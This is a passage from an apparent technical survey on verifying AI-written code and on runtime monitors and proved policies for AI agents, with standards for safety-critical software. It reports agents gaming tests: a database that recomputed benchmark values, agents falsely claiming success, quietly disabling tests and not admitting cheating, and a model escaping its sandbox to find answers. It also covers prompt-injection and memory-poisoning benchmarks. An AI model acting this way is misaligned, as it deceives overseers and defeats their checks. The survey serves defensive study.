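| Legibility | Each action shows which operation it belongs to | The same write to a directory block could create a folder, delete one, rename one or corrupt the disk |
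| Observability of inputs | The mediator has every fact on which the rule depends | A block write doesn't carry the user's permissions |
| Correlatability | The mediator can group actions by operation and put them in order | Several operations mix their unlabelled writes |
| Completeness | Every outside effect passes through the mediator | The driver can write directly to memory that it shares with the host |
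| Enumerable outcomes | The specification lists every result the device can return | The device returns an unlisted result, and the mediator has to guess what happened |
| Explicit durability | The program asks for data to be made permanent as a separate action | Whether data survives a crash depends on the order of the writes |

Block writes lack legibility, observable inputs and correlatability, and a mediator could recover this information only by rebuilding much of the file system inside itself. Mediation becomes possible one level up, where a program asks for a folder by name and the request carries the user's permissions. The overhead is high, though, because the mediator must track every name and a fingerprint of every file. Completeness, enumerable outcomes and explicit durability depend more on how engineers build the system around the mediator.

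In practice, a mediator should check actions at the same level of description as the specification. In the bank example from the first section, it could compare "pay 30 dollars to account `t`" with the customer's order, but it could hardly check "set row 5,812 to 70" against that order.

### Proving that a monitor does what it says

A faulty monitor can miss violations or block safe actions, so the monitor is part of the trusted computing base unless someone checks it too. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot, which a compiler translates into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves that the C code behaves like the Copilot program. People still have to judge whether the Copilot program expresses what they wanted.

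Their example is a thermostat. The monitor averages the last five temperatures, calls the function `heaton` if the average is below 18 °C, and calls `heatoff` if it is above 21 °C. It starts with five values of 19.5. A reading of 38.2 raises the average to 23.2, so the monitor calls `heatoff`. The next reading, 5.9, lowers the average to 20.5, so the monitor calls neither function.

In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream s. The C code can't store an endless stream, so it keeps five values in an array b and overwrites the oldest one at each step. If i marks the oldest value, the two programs agree at step n when

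s(n + j) = b[(i + j) mod 5] for j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

CopilotVerifier proves that this equation holds at the start. It then assumes the equation holds before an arbitrary step and proves that it still holds afterwards, that the C code stays inside its array, and that both programs call the same functions with the same values. By induction, the two programs agree at every step. Computer scientists call this relation a bisimulation. For the thermostat, a solver has to check five small claims about the start and 44 about the step.

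Building the tool took just under a year and exposed several bugs in the Copilot compiler. One affected `signum`, which gives the sign of a number. Copilot defines the sign of 0 as 0, but the C code returned 1. A monitor that used `signum` to tell whether an aircraft was climbing could have treated level flight as a climb.

Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers used the proof together with randomised tests to show that the monitors didn't crash and stayed within time and memory limits. The proof alone wouldn't have covered the time limits.

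The proof does not rule out every error on the drone. CopilotVerifier analyses the C code after the compiler Clang has translated it without optimisation, but users may switch optimisation on for the version that flies. The proofs about the 123 libraries avoided this problem by starting from the finished machine code. CopilotVerifier also does not normally work out the results of arithmetic on decimal fractions. It shows that both programs apply the same operations in the same order, which is enough to compare them but does not detect rounding errors. And if an engineer had swapped the names `heaton` and `heatoff` in the Copilot program, the thermostat would have heated a hot room, but the proof would still have succeeded.

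### A monitor for drone messages

MAVLink is a protocol that drones and their ground stations use to exchange messages. It defines the format of each message but doesn't enforce rules about message order. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo et al., 2026) describes a fault that this allowed in the flight software ArduPilot. To upload a flight plan, the ground station announces how many waypoints it will send, and the drone then requests them one by one. Because of a memory-management error, a drone could accept fewer waypoints than announced and fill the gap with waypoints from an earlier flight. It would then fly a mixture of the two plans. A detector that looks for unusual movement would not detect the fault, because the drone moves normally even though it goes to the wrong places.

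Their tool, Platum, generates a monitor from a description of who sends what to whom, in which order and with which values. If n is the announced number of waypoints and c the number received so far, the description requires that:

- n is at least 1 and below the storage limit,
- the drone requests waypoint c, and the station sends waypoint c,
- the drone reports success only if c = n.

Platum turns this into a state machine in C that runs between the station and the drone and checks each message before passing it on.

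"Verified" in the paper's title means less than it does for Copilot. Platum checks that no two choices share a label, that every loop contains a message, that no state is a dead end, and that every transition leads to a state that exists. These checks rule out a malformed state machine, but they don't prove that the C code accepts only the sequences that the description allows. Amorim and colleagues leave that proof for later. Their experiments used a simulator and one part of the protocol, and measured speed and memory. The monitor increased the relay program's running time from 9 microseconds to about 13, compared with 57 for an earlier system. That is fast enough, but we don't yet know how many faults or attacks the monitor would stop.

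The waypoint fault also shows that a monitor's placement limits what it can do. Suppose the station announces ten waypoints and the drone reports success after seven. The monitor can hold back the false report, so the operator knows something is wrong. By then the drone may already have the mixed plan in its memory, and the monitor can't remove it.

### Testing a proof's assumptions in the real world

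Copilot and Platum start from rules that people wrote, whereas ModelPlex starts from a proof and works out what must be measured to know that the proof still applies. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) designed ModelPlex for machines whose safety depends on physics as well as code. They warn that the proof guarantees nothing about the real system if that system departs from the model behind the proof.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) applies ModelPlex to a small robot in a corridor. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, V the robot's top speed, and ε the longest time between two decisions of its controller. In the model, the controller may choose any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise must stop the robot. To prove that the robot never hits anything, note that it can travel at most εV before the next decision, so the remaining distance is at least d − εV, which is not negative.

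From this proof ModelPlex derives a condition on each new speed v:

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0.

With a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and a decision at least every 0.2 seconds, εV is 10 centimetres. The monitor therefore accepts any speed up to the maximum at a distance of 30 centimetres, but only 0 at 8 centimetres. The check doesn't depend on how the controller chose the speed, so an AI model could have written the controller, or the controller could be a trained neural network. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) cites work that put controllers trained by trial and error inside such a monitor.

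Another condition covers the robot's surroundings. If the distance to an obstacle falls from 30 centimetres to 12 within 0.2 seconds, the robot can't have caused this alone, because it can travel only 10 centimetres in that time. Perhaps somebody pushed a box towards it. The robot hasn't hit anything yet, but the proof assumed that obstacles stay still, so it no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid a collision.

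If the controller picks a forbidden speed, the monitor discards that speed before it reaches the motors and stops the robot. VeriPhy can only signal an error when the box moves, because there is no choice to discard. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states more generally that a fallback can undo a violation if the action that led to it had no permanent physical effect. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback is safe only if there is a known limit on how far reality departs from the model, and otherwise it is a best effort.

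Forge did not prove the relation between its Java and the extracted model, B(I) ⊆ B(M). A monitor like the robot's can check this relation one step at a time while the program runs. This doesn't verify future steps, but if the extraction had dropped a condition, the monitor could block the first command that the model doesn't permit.

The condition on v is about real numbers, which a computer stores only approximately. VeriPhy keeps a lower and an upper bound on each value, both of which the machine can store exactly. If the bounds are too far apart to determine whether d ≥ εV, the robot can always stop, because the proof permits stopping at any distance. VeriPhy handles arithmetic more carefully than Copilot's proof, which treats it as a black box. VeriPhy also uses a verified compiler to extend the proof to machine code. Bohrer and colleagues still have to trust the cores of two proof assistants,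 a hand-written parser, the procedure that solves the arithmetic, and the isolation that keeps the controller from altering the monitor's memory.

### VeriGuard: a proved policy for AI agents

An AI agent that sends emails or cancels bookings also takes actions that are hard to undo. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built mostly at Google, that starts from a plain-language request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model writes a policy, which is a short Python function that allows or denies an action, and a contract that the function must meet. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities, or settles them itself if no user is available. It then tests the function and tries to prove that it meets the contract, using Nagini, a verifier for Python. If a test or proof fails, VeriGuard sends the failure back to the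 model. Once the function passes, VeriGuard calls it before each of the agent's actions.

VeriGuard therefore uses proof, tests and a monitor together, although the tests and the proof concern the policy and not the agent.

The main benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks agents in four ways, including hidden instructions in the text they read and false entries in their memory. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none did:

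| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, a language model judges each action | Under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The proof contributed little to stopping the attacks. Asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy also stopped all of them, and when Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. VeriGuard was better at leaving the rest of the task intact, but three of the four models still completed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer tasks under attack than without one.

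The response to a forbidden action makes a large difference to that cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and also block the call | 0% | 63.3% |

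With an explanation alone, the agent completed almost as many tasks as with any other response, but it sometimes took the forbidden action anyway. Blocking alone was safe but left the agent without a way to proceed. Similarly, in the repair loops for code, a specific message usually helped more than one saying only that the code had failed.

VeriGuard also classified every request correctly in a test about access to intensive-care records. In another test, about what users may do on websites, it caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed.

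The weakest step comes before the proved function runs, when a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the facts that the function needs, such as the list of recipients. If the model gets a recipient wrong, the function applies the policy correctly but to the wrong facts. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions to the model, the text gives one recipient's address but identifies another only by name, and the expected answer supplies an address for the second person at the same domain as the first. If that person's real address is at another domain, the policy would approve an email that it was written to stop. The driver's mediator avoids this problem by taking the block number from the kernel's request. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that a monitor is valid only if the step that turns the state of the world into symbols is correct.

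### SOTERIA: a proved plan and a monitor

SOTERIA, which broke no rules on its 207 tasks, has the agent write a plan before it acts, in the form of a small program whose steps are tool calls. SOTERIA then uses Dafny to try to prove that every call meets its tool's contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. The proof fails if, for example, the plan cancels a reservation without first checking whether anyone has flown. The planner then gets another try, up to eight in the main experiments. If some rules remain unproved, SOTERIA uses the best plan it has and warns the agent about them. The monitor then checks each actual call against all the rules.

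The monitor is necessary because the agent doesn't have to follow the plan. In an experiment on the 50 airline tasks, agents given an unverified plan broke rules 13 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 times with Gemini 3 Flash. Verifying the plans reduced these counts only to 10 and 24. Dividing the plans into reusable parts gave 12 and 22, and adding the monitor brought both counts to zero.

A proved plan is still a useful guide when the monitor blocks a call, because it contains another way to finish the task. He and colleagues attribute SOTERIA's high rate of completed tasks to the plan. Their experiment can't show how much the proof contributes, however, because they didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan.

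The benchmarks cover airline bookings, an online shop, and longer jobs with files and other tools (Toolathlon). The table gives results for two of the four models, as shares of all tasks:

| Benchmark and model | No guard: completed | No guard: completed without breaking a rule | SOTERIA: completed, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
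| Shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Shop, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |

In the shop, the unguarded Opus often collected all the facts it needed but then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. The plan specified the action to take.

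He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off. Their Toolathlon results don't fully support this. Out of 43 tasks, Opus completed 13 without a guard and 8 with SOTERIA. Eight of the 13 had broken a rule, but many of the violations on this benchmark were actions such as writing a file without first looking at the folder, which often does no harm. Whether the added safety justified completing five fewer tasks depends on what the skipped checks would have found.

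The gain in completed tasks is also less certain than the absence of violations. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three tries at each plan, SOTERIA completed 50.8% on average. AgentSpec, an earlier monitor without a plan, completed 48.0%, and the difference could be due to chance. SOTERIA broke no rule in any of the runs. With Opus, planning raised the cost of an airline task from 32 cents to about 80, although Toolathlon tasks became cheaper because the agent wasted fewer steps.

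### What refusing an action cannot do

A monitor can stop a program from doing something wrong, but it can't make the program do its job. A driver breaks no rule if it proposes nothing or always picks the worst permitted option. Hu and colleagues exclude both cases from their guarantee and suggest deadlines and a fallback. SOTERIA has the same difficulty with liveness rules, such as a requirement to read a file back after writing it, which its monitor can check only when the task ends. A verified plan includes the reading step, but the agent may skip it.

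A monitor also can't repair a wrong specification, and it enforces the mistake on every action. One of the airline's rules allows a customer to cancel a business-class booking. In one run without a guard, the agent upgraded a booking to business class just to cancel it, which the airline's policy doesn't permit. SOTERIA's two cancellation rules would accept this cancellation if nobody had flown and the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade, because the lookup would then report a business-class cabin. He and colleagues found rules that were missing or wrongly encoded by auditing the results, since the monitor couldn't report them.

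Refusal also works only if doing nothing is safe. It usually is for a disk, since the old data stays where it was. The corridor robot can stop, but stopping won't help if someone keeps pushing the box towards it. An infusion pump may have no harmless option. If its monitor refuses a wrong dose of a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, the patient gets none. A simpler backup controller then has to take over, or a nurse has to arrive before the pressure falls too far.

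## A database agent that passed its tests without storing the data

Tests, like monitors, can accept a program that doesn't do its job. In 2026 a coding agent at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a database that passed its tests and ran about six times as fast as earlier versions because it no longer stored most of the data.

### What the agent built

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write a complete key-value store. A key-value store is a simple kind of database in which a program saves a value, such as an address, under a key, such as a customer number, and later uses the key to retrieve the value.

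Jitskit starts from a specification of what the store must do, what hardware it runs on and what traffic to expect. The team's sample specification has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and an 8 GB memory limit. The agents write a version, test it, measure how many operations it completes per second, and try to beat that figure in the next round.

Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores partly because correctness looked easy to check. A read must return the last value written under that key, so a test can write values, read them back and compare the bytes. The test values came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small starting number.

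After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a sixfold jump in speed. The new version kept only 16 bytes for each key. When a test read a value, the store recomputed it with the benchmark's own formula, and every byte matched. At the sizes in the sample, the full values take 25 GB and don't fit in memory, while 16 bytes per key take 4 GB.

None of the automatic checks found the fault. A human reviewer was surprised by the gain, read the code, and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. A real customer's address does not come from the benchmark's formula, so the store would have returned the wrong data.

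Liu and colleagues also ran the coding tool Claude Code on their 18 specifications without Jitskit's extra agents. It cheated on at least four of them. On one of the four, based on traffic from a photo service, it again stored only part of each value and recomputed the rest. In another run, a version that kept a single bit per key appeared 37 times as fast.

### Which check would have caught it

In a later paper, *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, members of the same group (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) blame the failure on two gaps. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values users supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. They add that a machine-checked proof would have closed neither gap.

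That seems too pessimistic about proof in this case. The sample specification already says that a read returns the last value written. As a theorem, for every state s of the store, every key k and every value v:

read(write(s, k, v), k) = v.

Sixteen bytes have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, and 100 bytes have 2⁸⁰⁰. Many different values must therefore leave the same 16 bytes behind, and the store can't return the right one for all of them. The theorem is false for this store, so an attempt to prove it would have failed. Krentsel and colleagues are right if the proof also assumes that every v comes from the benchmark's formula, since the theorem is then true but useless. But someone stating a theorem would naturally write "every value". Particular values are needed only for a test, and the benchmark supplied convenient ones.

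A test could have caught the fault with less effort. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values in each run so that the store can't recompute them. The store would have passed a billion more reads of predictable values. Liu and colleagues also suggest restarting the store and putting its memory under pressure, but those tests might not be enough without the randomness, because a store that saves its 16 bytes per key to disk can still recompute predictable values after a restart.

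Krentsel and colleagues suggest a runtime monitor that compares each returned value with the one originally written. To save space, it could keep a 32-byte fingerprint of the value for one key in a thousand, which takes 8 MB for 250 million keys. With real data it would probably raise an alarm within a few thousand reads. By then the store would have discarded customers' data, so the monitor should run while the old database still holds a complete copy.

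*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly rewrote the compression library lean-zip to make it faster. If a change broke the proof that decompression restores the original data, it could not be accepted until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation. An agent could not have reached that speed by recognising the test files and dropping their contents, because the proof covers all data up to its size limit.

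A proof of correctness doesn't prevent gaming of the speed measurement. *The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026), a post on a blog that an AI agent apparently runs, discusses GenDB-V, a formally verified database engine written by agents. For separately built queries, its makers reported speeds 22 to 61 times those of two leading engines. Some of the code relied on how the benchmark numbers its rows. That code gave correct answers on every database but was fast only on data numbered that way. The database researcher Thomas Neumann was suspicious before opening the paper, because just moving the benchmark's data through memory takes about half as long as the existing engine Umbra needs for the whole job. Such an estimate takes very little work, and a loop could hold back any result faster than the estimate.

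Some of Jitskit's finished stores have a fault that is harder to test for. One store stops saving new entries when its search for a free slot goes past 64 places, which a comment in the code calls "extremely rare". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better testing may not be enough for such cases and that some form of verification is probably necessary.

### Why a loop makes this worse

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and b the chance that the check accepts wrong code. If right code always passes, the check accepts an attempt with probability p + (1 − p)b, and the share of accepted code that is wrong is

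(1 − p)b / ((1 − p)b + p).

With b = 0.05, about 3% of accepted code is wrong on easy tasks (p = 0.6), but 49% is wrong on hard ones (p = 0.05). For comparison, Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, in which 7.8% of the solutions marked correct failed the developers' own tests.

Repeating the attempt does not change this share as long as p and b stay the same. It does change how often the loop ends with an acceptance. After one attempt at a hard task, the usual result is a rejection, which does no harm. A loop keeps going until something passes. The table gives the chance that it ends with wrong code accepted, with b = 0.05 and independent attempts:

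| Chance that an attempt is right | 1 attempt | Up to 5 attempts | Up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 20% | 42% |
| 0 | 5% | 23% | 64% |

In the last row the generator cannot solve the task at all, so everything it gets accepted is wrong.

Attempts in a repair loop are not independent, and feedback can raise b. Krentsel and colleagues point out that every failure, error message and benchmark score reveals more about what the check rewards. The loop removes faults that the check can detect but leaves those that never produce a failure message. If b starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the 64% in the table becomes 96%.

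The detailed counterexamples that helped models repair their code can also help them pass a weak check with incorrect code. This risk is smaller when the feedback comes from a proof against a sound specification. However much a generator learns about such a check, it still has to write correct code to pass, unless it finds a bug in the prover.

Another problem is that Jitskit's loop looks for the fastest version that passes the tests, not the first, and skipping work makes a program faster. If 49 correct versions and one that skips required work all pass, and the faulty one is six times as fast, the loop delivers the faulty one even though only 2% of the accepted versions are wrong.

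Anyone running a loop can estimate b with a stricter check whose results never go back to the generator. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design to study training. The researchers reward small coding models for passing a leaky evaluator and use a strict one only for auditing. If a share L of programs passes the leaky check and a share S passes the strict one, and the strict one is always right, then

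b = (L − S) / (1 − S).

For example, if L = 60% and S = 58%, b is about 5%, the value in the table, even though the two pass rates look almost the same.

### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

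*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

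The differences between models are very large. The figures below come from Gray Swan and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
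| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Even a low cheating rate adds up over repeated attempts. If these rates applied to each of 20 independent attempts in a loop, at least one attempt would involve cheating in 15% of loops with GPT-6.2 Astra and 57% with Claude Fable 5.2. An average over scenarios could also hide cheating concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would average 4%, but every further attempt at a task like that one would involve cheating.

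These rates measure how often an agent cheats, not how often a check lets the cheating through, so they are not values of b. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that low-stakes cheating predicts trouble when the stakes are higher. The tracker doesn't test this, but InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

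Some kinds of misconduct are less common in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Around 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting success, and around 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them anyway.

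Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating did not.

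Most false acceptances may not involve deliberate cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents large projects with visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the results. One program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, but such exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. In a database project, for example, the code for joining tables and the code for grouping rows each passed its own tests, but a query that needed both failed. An agent can therefore have a high b without cheating if the visible tests check one feature at a time.

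### What the defences are worth

Hidden tests have the best evidence behind them. Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search engine against a public benchmark. The engine became heavily overfitted to it. After Luu's team warned the agent that they also had a hidden benchmark, the agent made the optimisations more general, and performance on the hidden benchmark became acceptable. This is a single case, but such a warning is easy to give.

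Hiding the tests would not have been enough for the Berkeley database, because it could compute any value that came from the benchmark's formula, including those in hidden tests. Hidden tests must also differ from the visible ones in whatever way the program might exploit. Jitskit now has an auditor, a separate agent that looks for such shortcuts and adds tests to block them. When one version relied on the keys being consecutive numbers, the auditor added a test that shuffled them with a seed the generator did not have. The replacement, which did not use the shortcut, was 17% slower.

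A hidden test also loses its value if the loop reports each result to the generator. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a final evaluation on inputs that nobody used during development. If that evaluation wrongly accepts 5% of wrong code, independently of the ordinary check, the probability b that wrong code passes both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. For the hard task with p = 0.05, the share of wrong code among accepted attempts then falls from 49% to about 5%. If both checks fail to detect the same faults, the share stays at 49%.

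File permissions can easily stop the generator from editing the specification or tests, which prevents the crudest cheating, such as disabling a test. This would not have helped in the database case, because the agent changed neither the specification nor the tests. A weak test suite, like a weak specification for a proof, is still weak when the generator cannot edit it, so somebody else must be able to strengthen it, as Jitskit's auditor does.

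Having separate authors for the code and the checks helps if they make different mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of a check with an obvious flaw. Its author's scoring tool rewarded agents for finding all the relevant files, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning every file in the project. The author withdrew that score the next day. The author also argues that adding three AI judges trained on similar data may reduce random errors but does little about behaviour that all three reward. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements.

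Although Jitskit's auditor is itself a language model, it caught several shortcuts that the tests had missed. But code audits could not detect two of the nine shortcuts that Liu and colleagues list, including the store that kept one bit per key. Ten audits also missed another fault, which corrupted three reads in 675 million, before a test that ran the program exposed it.

The separation also has to hold against an agent that tries to get around it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Krentsel and colleagues attribute the breach partly to an unchecked assumption that the sandbox was isolated. Lorica's *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (2026) recommends removing an agent's credentials or blocking its network access instead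 of telling it to stay away. Hidden tests should likewise be on a machine that the generator cannot reach.

Limiting attempts takes fewer resources than the other defences and is the easiest to assess. With b = 0.05, stopping after five attempts instead of 20 cuts the chance of accepting wrong code from 64% to 23% when the generator can't solve the task. The limit has almost no effect on easy tasks, and at p = 0.6 the loop still delivers right code 96% of the time. On hard tasks, with p = 0.05, the chance of getting right code falls from 45% to 21%.

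That is usually a good trade where wrong code could hurt someone, provided that the task then goes to a person and the loop doesn't release its best failed attempt. Someone also has to count attempts across restarts, because if an engineer starts the loop four times with a limit of five, it can make up to 20 attempts, and the 64% applies again.

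## What safety standards would ask of such a loop

Companies that put software in aircraft, cars, industrial machinery or medical devices have to show that it is safe before anyone relies on it. DO-178C is the standard for aircraft software, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, and IEC 62304 covers software for medical devices such as infusion pumps. These standards are older than AI coding agents, but they apply to code whether a person or an AI wrote it.

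### What counts as evidence

The more harm a failure could do, the more evidence each standard requires:

| Standard | Levels | Software at the most demanding level |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | E to A | A failure could prevent the aircraft from flying and landing safely |
| ISO 26262 | A to D | A failure could kill, in a common situation that the driver can hardly control |
| IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | In continuous use, the safety function may fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours |

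As Wei and colleagues explain, all three require evidence that people can trace back to the safety requirements. Companies usually present this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that it supports each safety claim. Forge is meant to produce such evidence for generated code.

DO-178C is very specific about tests. Testers have to derive them from the requirements and then measure how much of the code they exercise. Take this line from a robot's controller:

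```
if close and (moving or lifting): stop()
```

At Level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

| `close` | `moving` | `lifting` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | stop |
| no | yes | no | continue |
| yes | no | no | continue |
| yes | no | yes | stop |

If the tests never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. Some of LLMLOOP's tests record what the program already does. Such tests would not count here, because they are based on the code rather than the requirements.

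Engineers also have to trace every piece of code to a requirement. That rule might have exposed the Berkeley database earlier, since no requirement called for a random-number generator in the code that handled reads. But an agent that writes the trace could give a plausible reason for almost any line, so someone has to review the trace too.

At the higher levels, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer, or a tool that serves the same purpose, to carry out many of the checks. It does not address whether a second copy of the same language model counts as someone else, though the evidence on shared mistakes suggests that it shouldn't.

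### When a proof may replace a test

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, gives what Scott and colleagues call official guidance on the use of formal methods in certification. A company may replace some tests with proofs if it can show that:

- the specification is in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning,
- the proof method is sound, which means it never reports a false property as proved,
- every assumption behind the proof is justified, and
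- the compiled program keeps any property that was proved about the source code.

A proof runs no code, so it has no test coverage to measure. The company must instead show that the proofs fully cover every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or code that serves no purpose. It must still run some tests on the actual computer, because a proof can't reveal errors in its own model of the hardware.

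Several of the proofs described earlier would need more evidence to meet these conditions:

| Proof | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| Forge's proofs about a model extracted from Java | Evidence that the Java behaves like the model |
| Claude's proofs about 123 libraries | Evidence for the processor in actual use, and requirements beyond a normal exit |
| lean-zip's round-trip theorem | Requirements for the archive parser, and evidence about Lean's runtime |
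| Dafny programs without postconditions | A proof of any requirement at all |

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest levels, and IEC 61508 "highly recommends" formal proof at its highest. A company that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the choice. Neither standard has rules as detailed as DO-333's for replacing a test with a proof.

### A generator that nobody can qualify

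DO-178C requires a company to qualify a tool that writes code, such as a compiler, if the tool replaces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable, and DO-330 explains how to do this. A tool that generates Level A code needs about as much evidence as Level A code does.

A language model could hardly meet that standard. It may return different code for the same prompt, and nobody can trace its billions of parameters to requirements. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a talk for the avionics company Astra Labs, Seres (2025) calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". Engineers can still use an unqualified model if they trace and review its output.

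Scott and colleagues list three ways to establish that a code generator's output is right:

- prove the whole generator correct, as the developers of CompCert did for a C compiler,
- have the generator supply a proof with its code, for a separate program to check, or
- let the generator finish, then prove that this particular output is correct.

Proving the whole generator correct isn't feasible when the generator is a language model, but the other two methods work however the code was produced. CopilotVerifier uses the last one. Its developers chose it partly because they had too little time and money to verify the compiler, and a loop built around a language model can use it for a similar reason.

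ISO 26262 leads to a similar result. A company estimates whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product, and how likely later steps are to catch that error. If it is highly confident that they would, it doesn't have to qualify the tool. When evidence about a tool is unavailable, IEC 61508 also accepts measures that control the effects of the tool's faults.

Assurance then depends on the checker, and the rules for checkers are much less strict. Under DO-330, a prover that replaces tests needs one of the two least demanding of five qualification levels. This makes sense for ordinary tools, because a prover can only overlook an error, and harm follows only if the generator makes a mistake where the prover is faulty. An agent that keeps trying until the prover accepts its code is more likely to produce such a mistake, as the exploits for bugs in Lean's kernel suggest. A prover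 in such a loop should therefore meet a higher standard than DO-330 requires.

### What regulators have published

Regulators have written very little about AI that writes ordinary code for vehicles or aircraft, though they have written a lot about AI that runs inside them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI safety roadmap advises treating AI as a tool, assigning responsibility clearly and using the existing safety requirements. On that view, generated code has to meet DO-178C like any other code, and the company remains responsible for it.

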